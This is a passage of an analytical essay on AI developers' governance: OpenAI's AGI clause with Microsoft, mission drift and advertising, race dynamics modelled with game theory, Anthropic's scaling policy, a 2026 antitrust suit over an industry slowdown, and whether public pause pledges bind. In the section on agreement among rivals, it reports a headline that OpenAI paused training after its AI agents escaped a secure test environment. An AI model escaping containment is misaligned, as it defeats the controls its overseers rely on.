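The clause needed a test for when AGI had arrived, and the Charter's definition was too vague for a contract. Willison's history of the clause quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that a 2023 agreement had set a financial test, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system that outperformed doctors but earned little would not have counted, and Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay it in full.

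In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. But under the same agreement Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models the panel verified as AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. By October 2025 the safeguard had lost most of its effect, because a declaration of AGI would mainly change whether Microsoft's rights were exclusive and whether it had access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

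The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause has ended, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI gave up its power to keep AGI from Microsoft, its biggest investor, which is a loss for the mission if the nonprofit would ever have used that power. In return, OpenAI can now license its technology to others. Its staff also no longer have a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft's staff no longer have one to deny that AGI has been reached.

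### Testing the premises

Under its Charter, OpenAI could fulfil its mission by helping others, which weakens the claim that influence requires being at the frontier. Altman writes that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone". In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race. These statements are compatible with the premise that some careful developer has to be at the frontier. Showing that it has to be OpenAI requires the further premise that the others there would do worse. OpenAI's lawyers supplied this premise when they warned that for-profit companies with no commitment to beneficial AGI would overtake it. Here the argument from scale depends on the argument from competition and is no stronger than it.

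Commercial scale also makes it harder for a developer to help another developer. A merger with no payout would have cost the shareholders of a 100-person laboratory fairly little, and they had agreed in writing that it could happen. The same merger today would wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it belonging to people who invested after the cap was removed.

The need for computing power is the best-supported premise, but a good part of the demand comes from the business rather than from research, because serving each new ChatGPT user also takes computing power. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the 2019 announcement, made this point after leaving OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build only a safe superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that his company had raised $3 billion and that the gap between it and its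 larger rivals narrows after subtracting what they spend on serving customers and developing products.

Safe Superintelligence is the closest thing to a test of whether a developer needs products. When it started in 2024, it promised a business model that would insulate safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Investors funded it anyway, and by April 2025 they reportedly valued it at $32 billion. So investors will sometimes wait for a return, as OpenAI had hoped in 2019. But the $3 billion it had raised is about a fortieth of what OpenAI raised in February 2026, and the company had yet to show that it could keep up. Sutskever was also less sure of the plan by the time of the interview. He said it might change if AGI took a long time, and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work.

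OpenAI is right that donations fell far short. The $130.5 million it received would not pay for one modern data centre. However, the argument leaves out governments, which have funded particle accelerators and space programmes on a scale no charity could match. Public money would bring political control and perhaps military uses, so OpenAI might reasonably prefer investors, but that would not mean it had no alternative.

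Investors were willing to fund OpenAI in exchange for a return, and some accepted a limited one. Microsoft committed $13 billion while the cap on returns was in force. OpenAI has raised much more since the cap was removed, though investors also became more enthusiastic about AI companies over the same months, so removing the cap may explain only part of the difference. Investors' patience is also limited, so a developer that depends on their money has to keep growing to raise more. OpenAI's September fundraising proposal was poorly received. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) stayed at about $50 billion in the two months to the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections, according to headlines carried by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

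If all four premises are true, they justify only as much commerce as a careful developer needs to stay at the frontier, not every profitable product. They also don't cover how the need for profit affects the developer.

### Mission drift

Researchers who study charities and social enterprises use the term mission drift when another purpose, usually a financial one, gradually replaces an organisation's original purpose. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because managers can count revenue every month but can hardly measure benefit to humanity, and an organisation that misses its revenue target may have to close.

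In February 2026, nine months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was incredibly hard to survive economically while keeping the company's values. He was also implying that the company has values worth keeping. Even so, his admission is evidence against the idea that a public benefit clause and sincere founders are enough to remove the commercial pressure.

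Microfinance offers a good comparison, because many of its lenders began as charities making small loans to poor people and later sought profits. In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Mersland and Strøm examined 379 lenders in 74 countries. Their main measure was average loan size, since lenders that drift towards richer customers will make bigger loans. The average loan had not grown across the industry, but lenders tended to make larger loans when their average profit rose and when their costs rose. Lenders therefore did have an incentive to move towards richer customers, but efficient ones could resist it by serving poor borrowers more cheaply. Loan size is a crude measure, because a poor customer whose business does well may also borrow more.

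Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared changes at 237 American hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with changes at 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved by 2.2 percentage points at the hospitals that converted and by 0.4 at the others. The researchers found no difference in death rates, quality of care or the proportion of poor patients. An earlier study by Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) found that in the first year or two after a conversion, profits rose, staffing fell and more patients died, though the harm was much smaller afterwards. The researchers had suspected that new owners would cut quality in ways that patients cannot easily see.

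These findings suggest that drift is common enough to guard against but far from inevitable. They probably understate the risk for AI developers. Government insurance pays for much of American hospital care, and researchers can count deaths to measure a hospital's quality. Customers cannot see an AI company's safety work, and outsiders cannot readily tell when the company does a little less of it.

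OpenAI's lawyers cited Mozilla as a precedent. Mozilla is a nonprofit foundation whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser and earns money from deals with search companies. It has stayed committed to an open internet for over two decades. It also gets most of its revenue from Google, whose Chrome browser took most of Firefox's users.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's shift on advertising shows that a company can change its view of which means are acceptable. In May 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as "a last resort" for OpenAI, according to The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026). Twenty months later OpenAI announced plans to test ads on ChatGPT's free version and its $8-a-month plan. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links the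 reversal to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026.

OpenAI defends advertising in ChatGPT by appealing to its mission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes its finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that the mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". The company explains in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that keeping the free and cheap versions fast and reliable takes significant infrastructure. The argument is serious because, if a chatbot is as useful as OpenAI believes, a poor user is better off with a chatbot that shows advertisements than with none.

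OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also sets rules for the company. Under these rules, advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, advertisers do not see conversations, users can turn personalisation off, and OpenAI does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. During the test, OpenAI would show no advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. Outsiders could in principle check whether OpenAI keeps these rules, but no advertisement could disprove the first principle on the list, "mission alignment", which holds that OpenAI's pursuit of advertising is "always in support of" the mission.

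Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned as the test began. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she worried that OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", though she did not object to advertising itself and expected the first advertisements to follow the rules. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs because they think it has no hidden agenda, and anyone trying to manipulate them could use that information. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which in its early days promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies.

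Hitzig also denied that OpenAI had to choose between running advertisements and excluding the poor. She said it could use profits from some customers to subsidise others, submit to real oversight of how it uses people's data, or put the data under a trust with a legal duty to users. Her argument applies the test of necessity to a business model. Altman's published reply addressed a criticism that was easier to answer, made in Anthropic television commercials that showed chatbots interrupting private conversations with sales pitches. He said that OpenAI would obviously never run advertisements like that, and repeated that advertisements help people who cannot afford a subscription.

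OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October it covered 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used it. Expansion breaks none of the published rules, and OpenAI still cites them. So far, a billion dollars is only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue, or a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users in August. At that size, advertising gives OpenAI little reason to break its rules, but it also pays for little of the free service. If advertising grows enough to pay for most of that service, the incentive Hitzig described will grow too.

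### Directors' outside interests

Drift would matter less if the people supervising the company had nothing to gain from its growth. The 2019 rules partly ensured this by letting only a minority of directors hold a financial stake in the for-profit company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that the company had since strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up a whistleblower hotline and added five independent directors.

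But a director can profit from OpenAI's growth without owning any of it. In May 2025 the board included Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs an infrastructure investment firm that had joined Microsoft in a fund for AI data centres. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, sells access to models from OpenAI and its rivals through an app called Poe. Taylor, the chair, had co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. In the letter, the lawyers summarise his career at Salesforce, Twitter and Facebook but don't mention Sierra. These ties are not evidence that any director acted improperly, and a board without any such ties would have few members who understood the industry.

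Altman was reportedly not taking shares in the new company, but he has invested in businesses that deal with it. When OpenAI agreed a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that he was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. These steps work well for a single contract but not for deciding how fast OpenAI should grow, because a director with money in data centres would have to sit out most of the board's important decisions.

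## The argument that a less careful rival would build it first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not" and that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

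Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own existence. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its AI to have, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, having safety-focused developers at the frontier is better than leaving it to others.

This argument from competition has four premises and a conclusion.

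1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not this company takes part.
2. Whoever would otherwise build it first is less careful than this company.
3. By taking part, the company gets a real chance of building AGI first, or of making its rivals safer.
4. Its taking part does not make the rivals so much hastier that the benefit disappears.
5. A company that wants AGI to go well for humanity should therefore take part.

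The claim that AGI is coming anyway does not specify when it will arrive. If one company's decision not to build AGI delayed it by five years, governments and safety researchers would have five more years to prepare, even if someone else still built it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges the value of time, saying that the company might prefer a transition lasting centuries to one lasting years or decades. The claim also becomes more likely to be true as people act on it, because each company that enters the field believing AGI is inevitable gives the next one stronger evidence that it is.

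When OpenAI's founders worried about a less careful rival, they feared Google's power at least as much as its mistakes. Musk objected in 2016 to DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. A year later, Brockman and Sutskever told him that they too worried that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but that the control Musk was demanding over OpenAI would let him become a dictator if he chose. Within two years of founding OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, they doubted that it would be safer under Musk.

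The argument also has an international version, in which the less careful rival is China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

### A test for entering the race

Let *c* be the probability that the rivals' AGI causes a catastrophe if the company stays out, and *c′* the probability once the company has entered and the rivals are racing against it. Let *p* be the company's chance of building AGI first, and *r* the risk of catastrophe if it does. Entering lowers the total risk only if

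*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*c′* < *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company has a 40% chance of building AGI first, that its AGI would carry a 12% risk, and that its rivals' would carry a 20% risk if nobody hurried them. If the company's entry raises the rivals' risk to 25%, the total risk is 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 25% = 19.8%, slightly below the 20% if it stays out. If its entry raises the rivals' risk to 26%, the total is 20.4%, and the company has increased the danger it meant to reduce. A difference of one percentage point in the rivals' risk therefore changes the conclusion, and nobody can measure these risks to within ten points.

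Rearranging the formula shows that a rise of *p*(*c* − *r*)/(1 − *p*) in the rivals' risk exactly cancels the benefit. The table keeps the risks at 12% and 20% and varies the company's chance of winning.

| Entrant's chance of building AGI first | Rise in rivals' risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 25% | 2.7 points |
| 40% | 5.3 points |
| 60% | 12 points |

A small start-up therefore has almost no room for error, while a front-runner has a good deal. This is a problem for the founders of AI companies, who make the argument when their chance of winning is lowest. They also have to set *r* to the risk their AGI would carry if they built it in a race. A company that would accept a 12% risk with plenty of time might accept 16% with a rival close behind. At a 40% chance of winning, its margin would then fall from 5.3 points to 2.7.

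Entrants can reply that they mean to make their rivals safer, in which case *c′* may be lower than *c*. For a start-up with a 10% chance of winning, this influence matters more than the chance of winning, which takes 0.8 points off the total risk. Cutting the rivals' risk from 20% to 18% takes off another 1.8. Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of influence. It argued in 2023 that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in AI close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence of danger would probably have to come from large models too. Rivals can use whatever Anthropic learns. It also conceded the opposite risk, writing that it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which research motivated by safety "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies".

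### Models of a race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to study how much an entrant makes its rivals hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a simple model in 2016. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 (no safety work) to 1 (enough to rule out disaster). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI turns out safe. A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI between 0 and 1, with a lower value the more hostile it is to its rivals.

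Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.3. If each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because above that the other team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If each team values the other's safe AI at half its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The team behind could still win by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, but it would then have less than a 30% chance of building safe AI. It does at least as well by letting the leader win, since a 60% chance of an outcome worth half as much is equivalent to a 30% chance of building safe AI itself.

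In this model, a strong new entrant does harm by shrinking the leader's lead. Hostility toward a rival also does harm, even when it comes from sincere worry about what the rival would do with AGI. OpenAI's founders presumably had a sincere worry of this kind about Google. The model is less informative about companies that sell AI, because it assumes that safety work only slows a team down. A bank or a hospital may pay more for a safer AI system, and Anthropic's hope of a race to the top depends partly on such customers.

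Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model the contest between the United States and China as advocates of racing see it. Each state scores 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. In this prisoner's dilemma, racing scores higher whatever the other state does, but both states end up worse off if they race than if they both hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower two of the scores. They cut the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because haste raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control. They cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a rival could steal or copy the leader's models, or sabotage its data centres, before the lead became decisive. With these scores, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

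Both choices score 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so on these numbers racing is never the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need to show that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They argue that racing convinces the other side that restraint is hopeless, and so can cause a race that was only feared. They warn against reading much into the scores beyond their order, but taking them literally gives a sense of how strong this effect would have to be. If the rival has a 50% chance of racing when the state holds back, holding back scores 1.5 on average, and racing scores less only if it raises that chance above 75%. If the chance is already above two-thirds, racing scores better even if it makes the rival certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should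 do if its rival will race no matter what, because they think no actor is certain to.

A related paper, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), calls the contest a trust dilemma. In its example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it thought China's chance was below 10%, it would prefer not to. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where trusting the other side only makes cheating more attractive, each side is content to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Proof of a rival's restraint therefore matters a great deal.

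These papers concern states, and their optimism only partly applies to companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which weakens the international version of the argument. But American companies are plainly racing. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). A company cannot prevent a race that is already under way by staying out of it, but it can speed the race up by joining.

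Speed also reduces the value of the safety research that careful companies work at the frontier to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether models are dangerous, and the results are of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping. Advocates of racing answer that more capable models are better research subjects and can do some of the safety research themselves. That may make up for some of the lost research time, but laws and treaties would still take as long to make.

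### The Saviour's Trap and the unilateralist's curse

The argument from competition works for a company only if the company really is more careful than its rivals, and the company is usually the one making that judgment. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows what happens when developers reason this way. Two of them are deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if its AGI is safe, wins a prize *V*, while the other gets nothing. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe of size *D*, whoever deployed it. When the developers believe they are equally safe, each faces the same expected catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so *D* drops out of the comparison and even an enormous *D* deters neither of them. When a developer believes it is safer than its rival, its advantage from going first is

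π(self)·*V* − *I* + *D*·(π(self) − π(rival))

where the two πs are the probabilities it assigns to its own AGI and its rival's being safe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With risks of 12% and 20%, as in the earlier example, the premium is 8% of *D*. It grows with *D*, so the developer that fears AGI most has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan names this the Saviour's Trap.

The premium depends on a developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals. Two rivals can each believe this, in which case both will hurry and at least one is wrong. Tan finds the belief in Amodei's case for working at the frontier, in Musk's account of why he founded xAI, and in Altman's warnings about authoritarian rivals. The industry's history fits this pattern. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI as a corrective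 to both OpenAI and Google. Sutskever also left OpenAI, to found Safe Superintelligence. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, but the argument only requires a developer to be more careful than its worst competitor, and several could be.

Tan's model assumes that the rival will deploy AGI if the developer waits. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) get a different result for the period before a race starts, when mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results differ mainly on whether it is too late for mutual restraint.

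Even honest and unbiased founders would enter too often, because of what Bostrom and colleagues called the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them favours it. If founding another AI company would in fact do harm, and five groups each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Many of the founders worked together and read the same papers, so their judgments are not independent, which lowers the figure, but the self-serving bias that Yudkowsky describes raises it.

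One way to counter the curse is to treat other people's decisions as evidence. A founder who knows that several equally informed people rejected the same plan should be less sure of it. Because of the curse, the confidence of OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders is weak evidence that they were right to enter. But the curse does not show that they were wrong, since it gives no reason to hold back from a step that really would help.

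### George the chemist

Even if a company passes the test and its entry lowers the total risk, it might still be wrong to take part. In Bernard Williams's best-known example on this point, from 1973, a chemist called George has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man without scruples who will push the research much harder.

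If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. Williams objected that this view leaves no room for the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do after he refuses. George would have to treat the convictions around which he has built his life as one more preference to weigh in the total, and Williams argued that he would lose his integrity by doing so.

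Jonathan Glover, in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, was more willing to judge actions by their outcomes and asked whether excuses like the colleague's are true. He imagined a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each taking one villager's plate of beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every plate and says he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a person who contributes an imperceptible part of a large harm should count that part as his own. AI companies are in a similar position when they speed up the race. If ten companies each raise the risk by half a percentage point, each can call its own effect negligible, but together they raise the risk by five points.

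George's case supports taking part more strongly than an AI company's does. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, and by filling it George keeps the zealot out. When a new AI company starts up, the rival it distrusts goes on working, now with a competitor. The cases would match if George turned down the post and opened a second weapons laboratory. An engineer deciding whether to take a job at Anthropic or OpenAI is closer to George's position, because somebody else would probably fill the vacancy if the engineer declined.

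The earlier numbers illustrate Williams's objection. If the company's entry raises the rivals' risk to 25%, the total risk falls from 20% to 19.8%, with 15 points coming from the rivals and 4.8 from the company's own AGI. The company has taken on a 4.8% chance of causing a catastrophe itself to make one 0.2 points less likely overall. Someone who counts only outcomes will see a small improvement, but someone who thinks, with Williams, that people answer first for what they do themselves will think it comes nowhere near justifying the risk. The people exposed to the company's AGI have also not agreed to that risk. The two views differ less as the benefit grows. If the company could halve the total risk, refusing to enter just to avoid causing a catastrophe itself would look self-indulgent.

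Anthropic doesn't use competition as an excuse. Askell and Carlsmith write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that the company takes "full responsibility for our actions regardless". This is more candid than saying somebody else would have done it. It is also a demanding standard, because it makes the company answerable for the haste it causes in others as well as for the safety of its own models.

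### Whether Anthropic improved its rivals or hurried them

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework that required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. It hoped that other developers would follow in a "race to the top". In a post introducing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within months. It adds that some companies have installed filters like its own to block help with biological weapons, and that the thinking behind such policies has informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

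The order of events is consistent with rivals having copied Anthropic, but does not prove that they did. *Two Anthropics*, a critical blog essay, suggests that large laboratories facing similar pressure from regulators may have developed similar policies in parallel. The British government applied such pressure when it asked the leading companies to set out policies of this kind before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example may have influenced that request, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The essay also argues that the more successfully Anthropic competes with its rivals, the less reason they have to imitate it. That is not obvious, because companies often imitate a successful competitor, though they may imitate its products rather than its policies.

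What the rivals copied matters more than why they copied it. The spread of filters is better evidence of influence than the spread of frameworks, because a framework is easy to write, while a filter means refusing some customers' requests. Anthropic says that it could put these safeguards in place by itself, but that the stronger ones its earlier policy required at higher levels of capability might be impossible without collective action. It also says that it failed to create a consensus about the risks, partly because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. So the race to the top seems to have spread precautions that a company can take without falling behind. Anthropic has loosened its own policy where a precaution would have meant falling behind, withdrawing its pledge to pause in the same revision.

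Evidence that Anthropic hurried its rivals goes back to its first model. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as a careful developer should under the argument from competition. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race. A year later, *The Atlantic* reported that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had helped to persuade OpenAI's leaders to move quickly. If that is right, Anthropic hurried its main rival without releasing anything. Anthropic then began to release Claude, explaining in 2023 that the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

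Since then Anthropic has gone from holding back at the frontier to competing for the lead. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company's leaders of quietly walking back safety commitments, including an understanding that it would not push the frontier forward. Some people who remember such a promise may have mistaken an early strategy for a commitment. No one disputes that the company now buys computing power on a vast scale and has sped up its development. Competitors have to match that or lose customers.

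Nobody can know how AI development would have gone since 2021 without Anthropic. Some sort of race was likely anyway, because Google had invented the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, OpenAI already had GPT-3, and the price of computing power was falling. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, and their departure may have slowed OpenAI for a while. Even so, the evidence that Anthropic has sped up its rivals is stronger than the evidence that it has made them safer. Its investment and pace directly affect rivals' plans, while its influence on their safety has been real but limited to less demanding measures. Nobody knows whether the risk from rivals has risen by less than the few percentage points the argument allows. Askell and Carlsmith are right to call this a "bet", and everyone shares the risk of losing it.

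The case for staying in the race is stronger than the case for having entered it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would not go back to working as they did in 2020, so the risk of staying must now be compared with the risk of a race without Anthropic. The company is also much more likely to win than when it had seven founders and no product. This argument deserves suspicion because Anthropic helped create the conditions that strengthen it, but it may still be correct. It also applies to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none of the three companies will stop if they all accept it.

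### Agreement among rivals

Entering a race also has to pass the test of necessity, and the obvious less harmful alternative to outracing a careless rival is an agreement that both will slow down. Companies have said they would do this. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic offered in a 2026 report to pause if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. This is a sensible offer in a trust dilemma, because the company loses little if the others refuse and the race ends if they accept.

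On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further with an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, which began to take shape with the July staff statement. They also allege that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani reports that the companies had not responded to requests for comment as of the day after the filing.

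The plaintiffs argue that antitrust law forbids rivals to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the suit as a defence of safety, warning that AI could "kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies govern it.

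The plaintiffs' concern has some merit, because a few dominant companies could use safety as a pretext for fixing the pace of the whole market and shutting out newcomers. But the two routes the plaintiffs leave open, slowing down alone and government action, have worked badly so far. The July statement was about how hard it is to slow down alone, and Anthropic found that governments had moved slowly on safety and turned towards competitiveness. Companies do sometimes slow down alone. According to a headline Fortune carried in late September, OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment. But that pause followed an accident, and a company will find it much harder to stop for a danger that has not yet appeared.

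The lawsuit may well fail, because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and chief executives who publicly welcome an essay have not obviously agreed to anything. A detailed pact to slow down would carry more legal risk. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that a trade association may not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. Congress can make exceptions. Amodei anticipated this difficulty, writing that the government should mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. Altman said that work on safety need not wait for a waiver.

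Legal permission would not be enough to make an agreement hold. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because each company still gains by breaking them, and proposes changing how the prize is split between winner and loser. In Tan's model, the prize must be worth at least *I*/((1 − 2*S*)·π) before a developer rushes to deploy, where *S* is the loser's share of the prize and π is the chance that the AGI is safe. If the loser gets a quarter, the threshold is twice what it would be if the loser got nothing. If the loser gets half, nobody has any reason to rush. OpenAI's old profit cap shared the prize with humanity but left a losing company with nothing, so it did little to reduce the incentive to rush. An agreement between rivals to share profits would reduce it more, but would cause them even greater antitrust trouble than an agreement to slow down.

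Companies would also need to be able to monitor each other. Tan argues that reliable monitoring lets a leader slow down while its rivals are far behind, but that near the end of the race it could lead a company that sees another about to deploy to rush out an unsafe system of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful. They cite the Cold War to show that bitter rivals can make and verify agreements, but they admit that few proposals exist for enforcing an agreement on AGI.

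The argument from competition is weaker if the leading companies can agree to slow down. AGI at the present pace is then not inevitable, and a company that races without seeking an agreement has skipped a less harmful option. But a company may need to be in the race to have any say in stopping it. Academics and campaigners had called for a slowdown for years, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind answered within a day when a competitor proposed one.

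## Whether a published promise to stop or pause is binding

OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause their pursuit of AGI in certain circumstances, years before doing so would have required any sacrifice. OpenAI made its promise in the stop-and-assist clause of its 2018 Charter. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI has never acted on its promise, and Anthropic withdrew its own in February 2026. Neither company made a contract with anyone, so whether such a promise is binding is mainly a moral question.

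### Scanlon's account of promises

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains the duty to keep a promise by the expectations that promises create. Scanlon argues that a person must do what she said she would do if she deliberately led someone to expect it, knew he wanted to be sure of it, spoke to assure him, and both of them understood all this. She is released only if he consents or she has a special justification.

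Scanlon also describes a weaker duty. Anyone who leads others to expect something, even carelessly, must take reasonable steps to keep them from losing out as a result, and a timely warning is often enough. If a woman mentions that she will probably drive to the coast on Saturday and her neighbour plans to come along, she can change her mind as long as she tells him by Thursday. If she promised him the lift, telling him on Thursday isn't enough, because he wanted to be sure of getting it. Anthropic announced its change of policy before it had any occasion to pause, so whether that warning was enough depends largely on whether it had made a promise or only described a plan.

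Anthropic had made something very like a promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company said it was adopting its policy unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps "the most notable aspect" of it. As late as March 2025, version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI used the words "we commit" in its Charter. Companies publish statements like these to reassure people they know are worried, which is the situation Scanlon describes.

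Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued in 2003 that Scanlon's account is circular, since people usually trust a promise because they think the speaker is already obliged to keep it. An older view, which goes back to David Hume, treats promising as a useful social practice and promise-breaking as an abuse of it. The two views differ on what a company owes people who never believed its promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the withdrawal that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy. On Scanlon's account, the company probably owed him nothing, because it never gave him any assurance, while on Hume's view Yudkowsky's disbelief makes no difference. On both views, a company owes something to the people who did believe it.

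### Reliance, release and changed circumstances

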